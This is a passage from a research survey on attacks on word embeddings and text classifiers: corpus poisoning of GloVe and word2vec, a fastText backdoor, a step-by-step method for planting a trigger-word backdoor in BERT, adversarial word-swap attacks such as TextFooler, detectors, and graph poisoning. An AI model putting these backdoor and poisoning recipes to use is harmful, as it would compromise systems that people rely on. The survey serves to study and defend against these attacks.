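The third application builds a dictionary from two embeddings, one for each language. Words tend to have similar relationships in different languages. "Gato", for example, is related to the Spanish words for fish and eating much as "cat" is to the English ones. A program can therefore find a linear transformation that lines up the English and Spanish vectors. To translate an English word, it transforms the word's vector and finds the nearest Spanish one.

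The attacker invents an English word and makes it the nearest neighbour of a real one, so that a translation program gives the made-up word the real word's translation. Schuster and colleagues poisoned the English Wikipedia text used to train GloVe, and counted only attacks on real words that the program already translated correctly. For translation into Spanish, 72% of these attacks succeeded, without any change to the Spanish text.

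The 72% success rate is lower than in the résumé experiment, where 17 out of 18 made-up words reached the top of the list. The planning used a smaller safety margin, which would explain some of the difference. The transformation between languages also adds error, so a vector close to that of "cat" may still end up nearest to a different Spanish word.

Few translation services work this way now, and the result applies mainly to bilingual dictionaries for languages with little translated text. A later paper, *Putting words into the system's mouth* (2021), instead describes an attack on full neural machine translation systems through the single-language text that developers add to the training data. Repeating the clean, human-translated sentences more often during training gave partial protection but lowered BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, by more than 2 points.

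The résumé attack, the translation attack and the reverse attack on company names all used invented words. These are the easiest cases, but they're also realistic, since spammers and marketers can choose the words they promote. The evidence that an attacker can redefine a word people already use comes from the 100 random pairs and the hidden company names, where the attack needed more text or had a smaller effect.

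### Replications and later attacks

Searches found no independent replication of these experiments and no later attack on word2vec or GloVe that works through the training text, though relevant work may have been missed. The evidence for targeted insertion comes almost entirely from one research group and one set of programs. This is a concern because McGovern's starting WEAT scores differed considerably from those of Brunet and colleagues, supposedly with the same method and settings. A median rank of 2 would probably hold up despite such differences, but the success rates for SGNS might not.

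The closest later experiment is on fastText. In *Exploring Data and Model Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning-Based NLP Systems*, Marulli, Verde and Campanile (2021) poisoned a program that finds personal information in Italian court documents so that clerks can remove it. Their corpus had 19,927 documents. Court documents often give a person's name next to a legal role, such as "attore" (the party bringing the case) or "teste" (witness), and the program learns to use these roles as clues.

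Marulli and colleagues put five rare words, such as "pernicioso" and "sicofante", next to the roles in 5,000 of the documents. They trained one fastText embedding on the original documents and another on the altered set. They also relabelled personal information near the rare words as harmless in the recogniser's training examples. With this backdoor attack, the recogniser should work normally until one of the rare words appears, and then miss the personal information beside it.

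The researchers tested both versions on 2,500 clean documents and on a second set in which 500 of the 2,500 documents contained the rare words. Sensitivity is what share of the personal information the program found, and precision is what share of the text it found was actually personal information.

| Recogniser | Test documents | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 89.96% | 94.41% |
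| Poisoned | Clean | 89.02% | 93.24% |
| Clean | Some with rare words | 78.5% | 90.57% |
| Poisoned | Some with rare words | 86.52% | 94.58% |

On clean documents, the poisoned version lost only about a percentage point, which again would be hard to notice. In the last two rows, it did 8 points better than the clean version on documents containing the rare words. That is hard to reconcile with a successful attack, because the rare words should have made the poisoned version overlook personal information and do worse.

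Two figures count against one possible explanation, that Marulli and colleagues scored the programs against the attacker's false labels, so that a high score would mean the attack had worked. First, they list the same 125,000 pieces of personal information in both test sets, but relabelling some as harmless should have lowered the number. Second, the clean program missed about 14,300 more pieces of information in the second test set, which is too many for the false labels to explain. That set had an average of four rare-word phrases per document, and even if all 2,500 documents had four, there would be only 10,000 phrases. Knowing how often a rare word made the program miss the information next to it would settle the question, but Marulli and colleagues don't report this.

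We couldn't learn much about word similarity from the experiment even if the figures were clearer. Marulli and colleagues altered about a quarter of the documents, whereas Schuster and colleagues added less than a thousandth of a percent to their corpus per word pair. Marulli and colleagues also changed the labels along with the embedding, so we can't separate the two effects, and they didn't measure where any word moved. Their experiment is best read as they present it, as a preliminary warning that poisoned embeddings deserve study.

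Newer work on "corpus poisoning" is mostly about a different kind of attack. The term now often refers to planting documents in the collection a search engine searches, without changing how the engine was trained. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) replicates an attack of this kind, which generates harmful passages by swapping words one at a time. Li and Lupart (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, produced such documents in under two minutes each, about four times as fast as the quickest word-swapping methods.

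Researchers have since applied the idea of attacking co-occurrence counts to recommender systems, which learn from the products people buy or view together. *IndirectAD* (2025) describes how an attacker could promote a product with fake user histories. The attacker picks a second product that is easier to promote to the intended customers, then makes the two appear together in the fake histories, so the system starts recommending the first product to the same people. Because the attack changes the data rather than a particular model, it can affect different kinds of recommender, much as Schuster and colleagues' sequences affected GloVe, SGNS and CBOW.

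## Which attacks exploit word similarity without changing the training text?

An attacker can edit the finished vectors or change the input to a working system instead of poisoning the corpus. Related attacks work on graphs, where a program learns vectors for people, papers or web pages from the links between them. The table includes corpus poisoning for comparison.

| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Who is harmed |
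|---|---|---|
| Training text | Ability to add text to a public source such as Wikipedia | Anyone who later trains on that text, and their users |
| Finished vectors | Control of a vector file or model that others download | Anyone who uses the download |
| Input at use time | Ability to send text to a system and see its answers | The system's operator, and people who rely on its decisions |
| A graph | Ability to add or remove links, for example with fake accounts | Anyone who uses vectors trained on the graph |

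### Editing finished vectors

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, planted a backdoor in a text classifier by changing the vector of a single word. That word then triggers the answer the attacker chose. Their victim was BERT, a transformer language model from 2018, not a word2vec or GloVe file. BERT is a contextual model, but its first layer is a table with one fixed vector for each vocabulary entry, much like a static embedding. Yang and colleagues edited one row of that table:

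1. Choose a rare trigger word, such as "cf" or "mn", and the label it should produce.
2. Insert the trigger at random positions in ordinary text.
3. Run the classifier, measure how far its answers are from the chosen label, and adjust the trigger's vector to bring them closer. Every other number in the model stays fixed.
4. Rescale the vector to its original length so that it doesn't stand out, and repeat.

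The attacker needs a copy of the classifier to calculate the adjustments, but doesn't need its training data. Wikipedia passages worked instead, even for a film-review classifier, because the new vector only has to override whatever text surrounds it.

A sentence without the trigger never uses the changed row, so the classifier's calculation and answer stay the same. Retraining the whole model on the same Wikipedia passages changes the calculation for every sentence. The next table compares the two approaches. The success rate is the share of texts that switch to the attacker's label once they contain the trigger. Yang and colleagues inserted the trigger once per 100 words.

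| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy, one vector edited | Success rate | Accuracy, whole model retrained | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 92.55% | 92.55% | 100% | 62.39% | 81.54% |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 93.58% | 93.57% | 98.61% | 50.08% | 98.90% |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 97.03% | 97.00% | 99.94% | 89.25% | 21.98% |
| Does this passage answer the question? | 91.56% | 91.56% | 100% | 52.70% | 99.98% |
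| Do two questions mean the same? | 91.41% | 91.38% | 100% | 43.23% | 99.99% |

The small losses in the third column probably come from test texts that already contain the trigger. The attack was weaker when the attacker tuned the vector on short texts. A vector tuned on film-review sentences of about 10 words switched only 73% of product reviews, which average 78 words. Tuning on longer texts solved this problem.

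The backdoor can survive when users continue training a downloaded model on their own examples, as many do. After further training on clean film reviews, the trigger still worked on more than 98% of texts, probably because a rare trigger doesn't occur in the user's examples, so training changes its vector little. One model can also hold several backdoors. Yang and colleagues gave a five-class sentiment classifier a different trigger for each class, and nearly all the triggers worked every time.

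*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) extends the method to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It also uses rare words because changing their vectors hardly affects the main task.

### Trusting a downloaded file

A test of analogies or average similarity wouldn't detect a change to one of the 400,000 rows in a downloaded GloVe file. A published checksum (a short code calculated from the file's contents) can show that nobody has altered the file since its release, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

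A plain vector file is harder to exploit than a finished classifier, because the attacker has no classifier to tune a vector against. The attacker could instead copy the vector of a word like "superb" into the row for "cf". If someone later trained a sentiment classifier on the file without adjusting the vectors, it would treat "cf" the same way as "superb". Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and the copied vector would probably have less effect than one tuned to override the other words in the input.

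The suggested check is to insert each rare word in the vocabulary into a few clean sentences and look for any word that makes the classifier give every sentence the same label. This should find most single-word triggers, but it would miss a backdoor that needs two words together, and it requires a classifier to test.

### Why opposites are neighbours

Attacks on the input use word vectors to find substitute words, without changing the vectors. The attacker replaces a few words in a text with near neighbours, hoping to change the classifier's output while preserving the meaning for a reader. Raw GloVe neighbours are poorly suited to this because they can have different or even opposite meanings. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "east" as "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast",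 and those of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

Opposites such as "expensive" and "inexpensive" get similar vectors because they appear with nearly the same words, a relationship called second-order proximity. Better training wouldn't fix this, since the co-occurrence counts contain little that would separate them.

Counter-fitting adds it from outside, using lists of synonyms and antonyms to adjust a finished embedding. Let d(u, v) = 1 − cos(u, v) be the distance between two words. The method moves the vectors to make the sum of three penalties as small as possible:

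- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which disappears once the vectors are at right angles or further apart
- for each pair of synonyms, d, which disappears once they point the same way
- for each pair that were close neighbours originally, max(0, d − d₀), where d₀ is their original distance, so that words without an entry in the lists keep their neighbours

The method takes under two minutes on a laptop with 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. It raised GloVe's correlation with SimLex-999, a set of human ratings of word similarity rather than association, from 0.41 to 0.58. Separating the antonyms listed in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word meanings, raised it to 0.52 on its own. Afterwards, the neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly", but those of "British" included "London" and "BBC", which are not synonyms for it.

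### Swapping words to fool a classifier

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm to replace words with their neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe embeddings. The algorithm starts with 60 copies of a text and swaps one word in each. For each swap, it takes the word's eight nearest neighbours, keeps the four that best fit the surrounding words according to a language model, and picks the one that most increases the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. It then combines pairs of the better copies, swaps another word, and repeats for up to 20 rounds. The attacker sees only the classifier's answers and confidence scores.

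One attack replaces words in the input with similar ones. In one film review, changing "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters" switched a classifier's verdict from negative to positive. The attack fooled the classifier 97% of the time, changing 14.7% of the words on average. It succeeded 70% of the time against a program that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Those sentences averaged only nine words, so the attack had fewer words to change.

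TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues' *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), is a faster method. It deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier depends on it, then goes through the words starting with the most important. For each word, its candidate replacements are up to 50 counter-fitted neighbours with the same part of speech. It uses a separate model to compare whole sentences and rejects any replacement that changes the sentence too much.

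The table shows classifier accuracy before and after the attack. The LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, used GloVe vectors.

| Texts | LSTM | BERT | Words changed for BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Full film reviews | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Business reviews | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% |
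| News topics | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Real or fake news | 94.0% → 16.4% | 97.8% → 19.3% | 11.7% |

The attack depends heavily on which words it replaces. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in the film-review sentences but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The attack also needs an average of 1,134 queries to BERT for each full film review, so a service could make it much harder by limiting queries.

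### Do the swaps preserve the meaning?

The first human checks suggested that the altered texts mostly kept their original meaning. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. Jin and colleagues found 92% agreement on film-review sentences, and their judges gave the altered versions an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1.

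In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) thought that asking people whether two texts are similar was too easy a test, since texts that differ by a few words look similar whatever those words mean. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one TextFooler example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When they adjusted TextFooler to accept only closer neighbours and more similar sentences, and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

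In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated that 96–99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. They had people rate word swaps in short fragments with the changed word highlighted. For TextFooler, only 24% of the swaps scored above "somewhat agree". They count an attack as valid only if every swap in it passes, and they assume the swaps are independent, so an attack with three swaps has a 0.24³, or 1.4%, chance of being valid. They think this assumption overstates the share of valid attacks, because readers are harder to satisfy when several words change. But good swaps may cluster in texts whose words have many synonyms, which would make the true share higher than estimated.

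Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked at the neighbour lists themselves. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles and compared the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of each with WordNet:

| Type of neighbour | Average number out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense used in the text | 0.22 |
| Synonym in a different sense | 1.01 |
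| Another form of the same word | 1.55 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| Anything else | 27.22 |

Counter-fitting had removed the antonyms but hadn't turned the remaining neighbours into synonyms. Requiring a higher cosine similarity doesn't solve this, because similarity was poor at separating synonyms in the right sense from those in the wrong sense (0.63, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1), though it separated true synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly (0.98). A static embedding gives "show" one vector for all its senses, which helps explain how TextFooler produced "One man testify the ransom money to the other". WordNet is a strict standard, though, and some of the 27 other words could be acceptable in context, but Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to judge them.

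These findings are consistent with the 92% agreement on sentiment. A clumsy rewrite can lose part of a review's meaning and still be obviously negative, so a classifier that labels it positive is wrong. But the later studies undermine the stronger claim that BERT fails on ordinary synonyms. Someone trying to get abuse past a filter may only need readers to understand the message.

### Detecting unusual words

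Word-swapping attacks tend to replace common words with ones that are rarer in the training data, so the classifier has less evidence about them. In Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues' *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), the words that the genetic attack removed from film reviews typically appeared about 670 times in the classifier's training data, and their replacements about 40 times.

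Their detector reverses the swaps by replacing each rare word with the most frequent of its GloVe neighbours and WordNet synonyms. It then runs the classifier again and flags the text as an attack if confidence in the original answer drops sharply. In one example, it changed "impertinent odoriferous" back to the original "smart sweet".

Mozes and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, against the genetic attack and PWWS. PWWS takes replacement words from WordNet instead of an embedding.

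| Texts | Attack | Attacks detected | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | Genetic | 81.5% | 9.3% | 85.4 |
| Full film reviews | PWWS | 76.4% | 9.3% | 82.3 |
| Film-review sentences | Genetic | 57.0% | 11.4% | 67.7 |
| Film-review sentences | PWWS | 65.6% | 11.4% | 74.2 |

The F1 scores apply when half of all inputs are attacks. If only one review in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 116 false alarms for every attack it caught. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

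An attacker who knows about the detector could choose only replacements that are as common as the original words. In preliminary tests, this restriction made attacks considerably less successful because it left fewer candidate words. Mozes and colleagues did not establish how well their detector would work against these restricted attacks.

Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, trained a detector on how much each word contributes to the classifier's answer. Against PWWS attacks on an LSTM, it scored an F1 of 96 on full film reviews and 77 on sentences, while the frequency method scored 77 and 63. But the detector learns from examples of attacks, and they trained and tested it on the same kind of attack.

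To make the classifier itself more robust, Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts with random neighbour swaps, then had it classify eight randomly altered versions of each input and combined the answers. TextFooler's success rate on news topics fell from 85% to 4%, while accuracy on normal text fell by less than a point. Much of the improvement came from combining the answers, but they seem to have tested this step on attacks designed for the model without it. An attacker who could query the complete system might do better.

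These attacks still use GloVe neighbours. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) present GAversary, a new genetic algorithm that takes replacement words from GloVe. They describe this as a difference from earlier genetic attacks, although Alzantot and colleagues had used counter-fitted GloVe vectors in 2018. The success and detection rates above are for LSTMs, BERT and RoBERTa, so they are a poor guide to how current language models would respond.

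### Rewiring a graph

A graph is a set of nodes, such as people or scientific papers, joined by links called edges. DeepWalk and node2vec adapt word2vec's skip-gram method to learn a vector for each node. Both generate walks by starting at a node and repeatedly following a random link, though node2vec biases the choice of link. They treat each walk as a sentence and each node as a word, so nodes that often appear near each other on walks get similar vectors. Changing a link changes the possible walks, and therefore the "text" that the methods learn from.

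Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, studied which links an attacker should change. They build on a proof that, under certain assumptions, DeepWalk factorises the matrix with entries log max(Mᵢⱼ, 1), where

Mᵢⱼ = (1/b) · ( average over r = 1 to T of (Pʳ)ᵢⱼ ) / ( dⱼ / V )

Here (Pʳ)ᵢⱼ is the probability that a walk from node i is at node j after r steps, T is the window size and b is the number of negative samples. Node j has dⱼ links, and V is the sum of dⱼ over all nodes, so dⱼ / V is the share of visits that j would get by chance. This is the shifted PPMI matrix from SGNS.

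An embedding with k dimensions keeps the k strongest patterns in this matrix and loses the rest. The strengths of the patterns are the matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The size of the lost part is √(σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …). The attacker looks for changes that maximize this loss, so that the vectors describe the graph badly.

Recalculating the singular values for every possible change would take too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead use eigenvalue perturbation, which estimates how a small change to a matrix shifts its eigenvalues. They calculate the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors u of the original graph once, from the equation Au = λDu, where A records which nodes have links and D how many each has. Adding a link between nodes i and j then changes an eigenvalue by approximately

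Δλ = 2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²)

and removing one changes it by the same amount with the opposite sign. Each estimate needs only two entries of an eigenvector. From the new eigenvalues, the method estimates the loss for each possible change, then makes the changes with the highest estimates. On a network of citations between papers, these estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss, compared with 0.11 for an estimate from gradients.

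To measure the damage, Bojchevski and Günnemann retrained the embeddings and used them to predict each node's category. The table gives the percentage change in F1 after removing 500 links from each of two citation networks, Cora (6.3% of its links) and Citeseer (13.6%). For comparison, it also shows the effect of removing the 500 most central links.

| Embedding method | Cora, attack | Cora, most central | Citeseer, attack | Citeseer, most central |
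|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, matrix factorisation | −5.22 | −0.71 | −9.68 | −2.15 |
| DeepWalk, SGNS | −4.71 | −1.22 | −11.47 | −2.33 |
| node2vec | −3.48 | −0.64 | −10.24 | −1.01 |

The attack designed for the factorised matrix also worked against SGNS training and node2vec, much as corpus poisoning transfers between embedding methods. Adding links did more damage in a network of political blogs, where 6% more links lowered performance by over 23%.

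A separate attack tried to get one chosen node misclassified. It succeeded for 78% of the nodes in Cora, compared with 34% for random changes. The attacker had a generous budget of three more changes than the node had links, so for a paper with four links, they could remove all four and add three others. Nodes with few links were easier to misclassify, just as rare words are easier to move.

*Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) instead uses gradients to choose links that cause wrong predictions about which nodes are connected. Schuster and colleagues considered both methods impractical for text. Gradient attacks have to factorise the matrix again at every step, and even Bojchevski and Günnemann's shortcut would take too much computation for a vocabulary of millions of words. An attacker on text also has to turn the chosen changes into word sequences,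 whereas an attacker on a graph can add a link directly.

### Fragile similarities or existing errors?

Of these attacks, only the ones on graphs show that learned similarities are fragile, because they change the data and training then produces different vectors. These graph attacks are closely related to corpus poisoning, but they changed several percent of the links, a far larger share of the data than a text attack needs to move one word. Editing a finished vector would work however robust the training had been, so Yang and colleagues' results are evidence about whether downloaded vectors can be trusted and how much one input vector can affect a classifier.

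Word-swapping attacks exploit existing errors in the neighbour lists and the classifier, and they can work without an embedding. In Hauser and colleagues' tests on business reviews, PWWS fooled BERT 92% of the time with replacements from WordNet, and TextFooler fooled it 90% of the time with neighbours from a counter-fitted embedding.

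## Why does some structure survive when the counts are changed?

Corpus poisoning can move a chosen word a long way, but much of an embedding's structure changes little when researchers remove the counts that seem to support it. For example, word2vec can still match many countries with their capitals after training on text in which no sentence contains both a country and its capital. This is probably because many other words carry the same information. That redundancy protects patterns that many words share, but it protects the position of any single word much less.

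### The strongest patterns in the counts

Levy and Goldberg showed which matrix SGNS would reproduce if its vectors were long enough, but not which parts of the matrix short vectors keep. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a simplified version of word2vec. They use a close relative of the PMI matrix. If E is the count that chance would produce for words i and j, the entry for that pair is

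M*ᵢⱼ = ( Xᵢⱼ − E ) / ( ½ · (Xᵢⱼ + E) )

This is the difference between the observed count and the chance count, divided by their average.

| Observed count ÷ chance count | M* | PMI (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | minus infinity |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 6.91 |

The two measures nearly agree for pairs that occur about as often as chance predicts. They differ at the extremes because every entry of M* stays between −2 and 2, no matter how much text an attacker adds or deletes.

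A symmetric matrix like M* is a sum of patterns called eigenmodes, or modes. Each mode has an eigenvector φ, which contains one number per word, and an eigenvalue λ, which measures the mode's strength. Multiplying the matrix by φ gives λφ. The matrix entry for words i and j is the sum of λ · φ(i) · φ(j) over all the modes.

Suppose the vocabulary is "android", "app", "tulip" and "soil". The entries are 0.5 for words on the same subject (including each word with itself) and −0.5 for words on different subjects. A single mode with the eigenvector (½, ½, −½, −½) and an eigenvalue of 2 reproduces all sixteen entries. For example, the entry for "android" and "tulip" is 2 · ½ · (−½) = −0.5.

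Karkada and colleagues proved that their simplified word2vec, with d numbers per word, keeps only the d strongest modes. The coordinate of word i on a mode is √λ · φ(i), so each word in the small example would get either 0.71 or −0.71. The model learns the modes one at a time, starting with the strongest.

The proof replaces word2vec's loss with an approximation that is accurate when the dot products are small. It also gives each word one vector instead of two and weights all word pairs equally in the loss. To test how much these changes matter, Karkada and colleagues trained both versions on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. Word2vec solved 68.0% of a standard set of analogies and the simplified version solved 65.1%. Calculating the modes of M* directly, without training, gave 66.3%. The same calculation gave 50.6% with the PPMI matrix and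 8.4% with the PMI matrix, which has extreme values for pairs that rarely occur together.

The strongest modes correspond to broad topics. The words closest to the first three are personal names, government words such as "council", and geographical words such as "located" and "north". By the hundredth mode, the closest words have no obvious connection.

Karkada and colleagues didn't test the theory on GloVe. M* divides out word frequency, so two words with the same contexts should get the same vector however common they are. Wilson and Schakel's CBOW vectors didn't quite behave this way, so the theory may be less accurate for rare words, which are the easiest to attack.

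### Deleting the evidence for an analogy

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested whether word2vec can learn a relation without training on sentences that state it. They started with about 106 million sentences from the web. For each relation, such as countries and their capitals, they deleted every sentence that contained both words of any test pair. They then trained a 300-dimensional CBOW model on the remaining sentences and tested it on analogies such as "Muscat is to Oman as Tokyo is to what?"

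Deleting sentences also makes the test words rarer, which could lower the scores by itself. To control for this, Chiang and colleagues ran another version in which they replaced each deleted sentence with two new ones, each containing one word of the pair. In the strictest version, they replaced every sentence containing any two words from the relation's word list, including sentences that mentioned both Muscat and Tokyo.

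| Relation | Sentences with a pair | Accuracy, original text | Pairs deleted | Pairs replaced | Any two words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known capitals | 49,248 | 61.7% | 53.0% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| Capitals worldwide | 79,060 | 49.4% | 31.3% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Currencies | 4,260 | 8.7% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| US cities and states | 96,666 | 14.1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Family (king, queen) | 450,875 | 91.1% | 85.0% | 82.0% | 72.9% |
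| Nationalities (Greece, Greek) | 145,064 | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Average of these six | | 51.9% | 43.7% | 43.9% | 42.7% |

On a second test with 20 relations, deleting the pairs lowered average accuracy from 18.3% to 16.2%, and the strictest version lowered it to 16.0%. Results with Wikipedia were similar. Accuracy improved on some relations, such as opposites like "before" and "after", where it rose from 27.6% to 35.1% in the strictest version.

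Most of the structure therefore survives on average, but some losses are large. For capitals worldwide, deleting 0.07% of the sentences removed more than a third of the correct answers. Many of the new errors were near misses. For the Spanish counterpart of Canberra, the model ranked Madrid fifth, behind other Spanish cities such as Barcelona and Valencia. The correct capital was still among the 50 nearest words 79% of the time, compared with 91% before the deletion.

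Analogy scores are also an imperfect measure of whether a relation has survived. Chiang and colleagues point out that looking up nearest neighbours does nearly as well on some of these tests. Some correct answers may therefore show only that "Madrid" is still close to "Spain", not that the model has kept a consistent direction from countries to capitals.

The relations may survive because second-order proximity can link words that never appear together. For example, *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarities* (2008) reports that "internet" appears 131 times and "web" 94 times in 24 million words of the French newspaper *Le Monde*, but the two never appear together.

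*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains the surviving analogies with a model in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes. "King" is royal and male, "queen" is royal and female, and "man" and "woman" differ from them only in not being royal. Each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others, so the PMI of two words is a sum with one term per attribute. Changing "man" to "woman" therefore shifts the vector by the same amount and in the same direction as changing "king" to "queen", which gives king − man + woman = queen.

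In this model, d attributes produce 2ᵈ words. Every word has a value for gender, so the whole vocabulary contributes to the gender mode, and its eigenvalue is proportional to 2ᵈ. Erasing the direct link between each word and its opposite-gender partner changes only one entry in each row. Korchinski and colleagues show that the total size of this change grows no faster than √(2ᵈ), so the missing pairs matter less as the vocabulary grows. With 12 attributes, ignoring constant factors, the change is at most 64, while the eigenvalue is 4,096.

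They also tested this on a matrix built from Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Setting the PMI of every pair in an analogy family to zero lowered accuracy only slightly. They describe the result in terms of removing pairs from the corpus, but in this test they edited the matrix and didn't delete any text. A PMI of zero means that a pair occurs as often as chance predicts, so this is a milder change than deleting every sentence that contains the pair.

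The analogies did break down when Korchinski and colleagues kept many more dimensions, because the embedding then included weak modes created by the edit. Random noise had a similar effect. In an artificial vocabulary with 12 attributes, analogies still worked well after the researchers discarded 85% of the words and added noise to the remaining entries, but only up to a certain number of dimensions.

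### The circle of months

If we plot the word vectors of the twelve months along the two directions in which they vary most, they form a circle in calendar order. In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues trace this to the fact that how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The eigenvectors of a matrix of counts with this property are waves. The two strongest are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

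They then removed the counts that seem to produce the circle. They built M* from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and set all 144 entries between months to 0. In the abstract they describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but according to the appendix they edited only the matrix. Setting the entries to 0 is again milder than deleting the sentences, which could push the entries down to −2.

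With 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The directions for the plot were chosen without "May" because it is also a verb. The dot products between the month vectors closely matched the erased entries, so the rest of the matrix contained enough information to reconstruct them.

The order of the months can still be recovered from other seasonal words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. To test this, Karkada and colleagues built much smaller matrices from the twelve months and a few helper words, with the entries between months still at 0. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The reconstruction improved with more helper words, and seasonal words worked better than randomly chosen ones.

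The time of year acts as a latent variable, something that affects the text without appearing in the counts directly. Karkada and colleagues assume that word i is most common at some time of year tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · ( 1 + g(t − tᵢ) )

where g is highest at zero and falls off on either side. If the season is the only thing that links two words, averaging over the year gives a PMI that depends only on the gap between tᵢ and tⱼ. The months are then just twelve of many words with a place on the same circle. With N seasonal words, the eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow in proportion to N, while the number of entries between months stays at 144.

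The circle survives only because the embedding compresses the matrix. An embedding with enough dimensions to keep every mode would reproduce the edited matrix, including the zeros between months. This one has only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, so it reproduces the strong seasonal waves and loses much of the edit. Karkada and colleagues found the same circle in a language model. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) traces concepts in a simplified language model to the main patterns in its training data.

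### A thousand words that share one mode

To see how much protection a shared mode gives, suppose a thousand words are all related to winter and every entry of M* between them is 0.1, so each pair occurs together about 10% more often than chance predicts. They share one mode with an eigenvalue of 1,000 · 0.1 = 100. Its eigenvector gives each word the same number, 1/√1,000, or about 0.032.

Now someone deletes every passage in which any two of twelve chosen words appear together. The entry for each pair of those words falls from 0.1 to −2, the lowest possible value. Each chosen word's row contains 11 of these entries, so its sum falls by 11 · 2.1 = 23.1, from 100 to 76.9.

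To first order (ignoring the knock-on effects of the change), each of the twelve words loses about 23% of its coordinate on the winter mode, while the coordinates of the other 988 hardly change. The eigenvector turns by about 0.025 radians, or 1.4 degrees. Solving the example exactly gives a loss of 19% and a turn of 0.021 radians. If the entries had fallen only to 0, as in the experiment with the months, the loss would have been about 1%.

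After the deletion, the entries of −2 create a new mode with an eigenvalue of about −23, which affects mainly the twelve words. An embedding that keeps only the strongest mode discards this new one, and all thousand words still point the same way. However, standard word2vec has two vectors per word, so it can also learn modes with negative eigenvalues. If it kept this one as well, the winter mode would be nearly intact, but the cosine similarity between the twelve words and the other 988 would fall from 1 to about 0.14.

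### Why one word can still move

The attacks succeed because a word's position depends on its own row of the matrix. By the definition of a mode, multiplying row i by the eigenvector gives λ · φ(i). The word's coordinate on that mode is therefore

√λ · φ(i) = (1/√λ) · Σⱼ M*ᵢⱼ · φ(j)

The sum uses only the entries in row i, so a word's own row determines its position on the modes, which are set by the other words. Deleting the links between twelve words changes 11 entries in each of their rows, but the other 989 still reflect the word's old position. An attacker can instead change the entries that place the word near its new neighbours.

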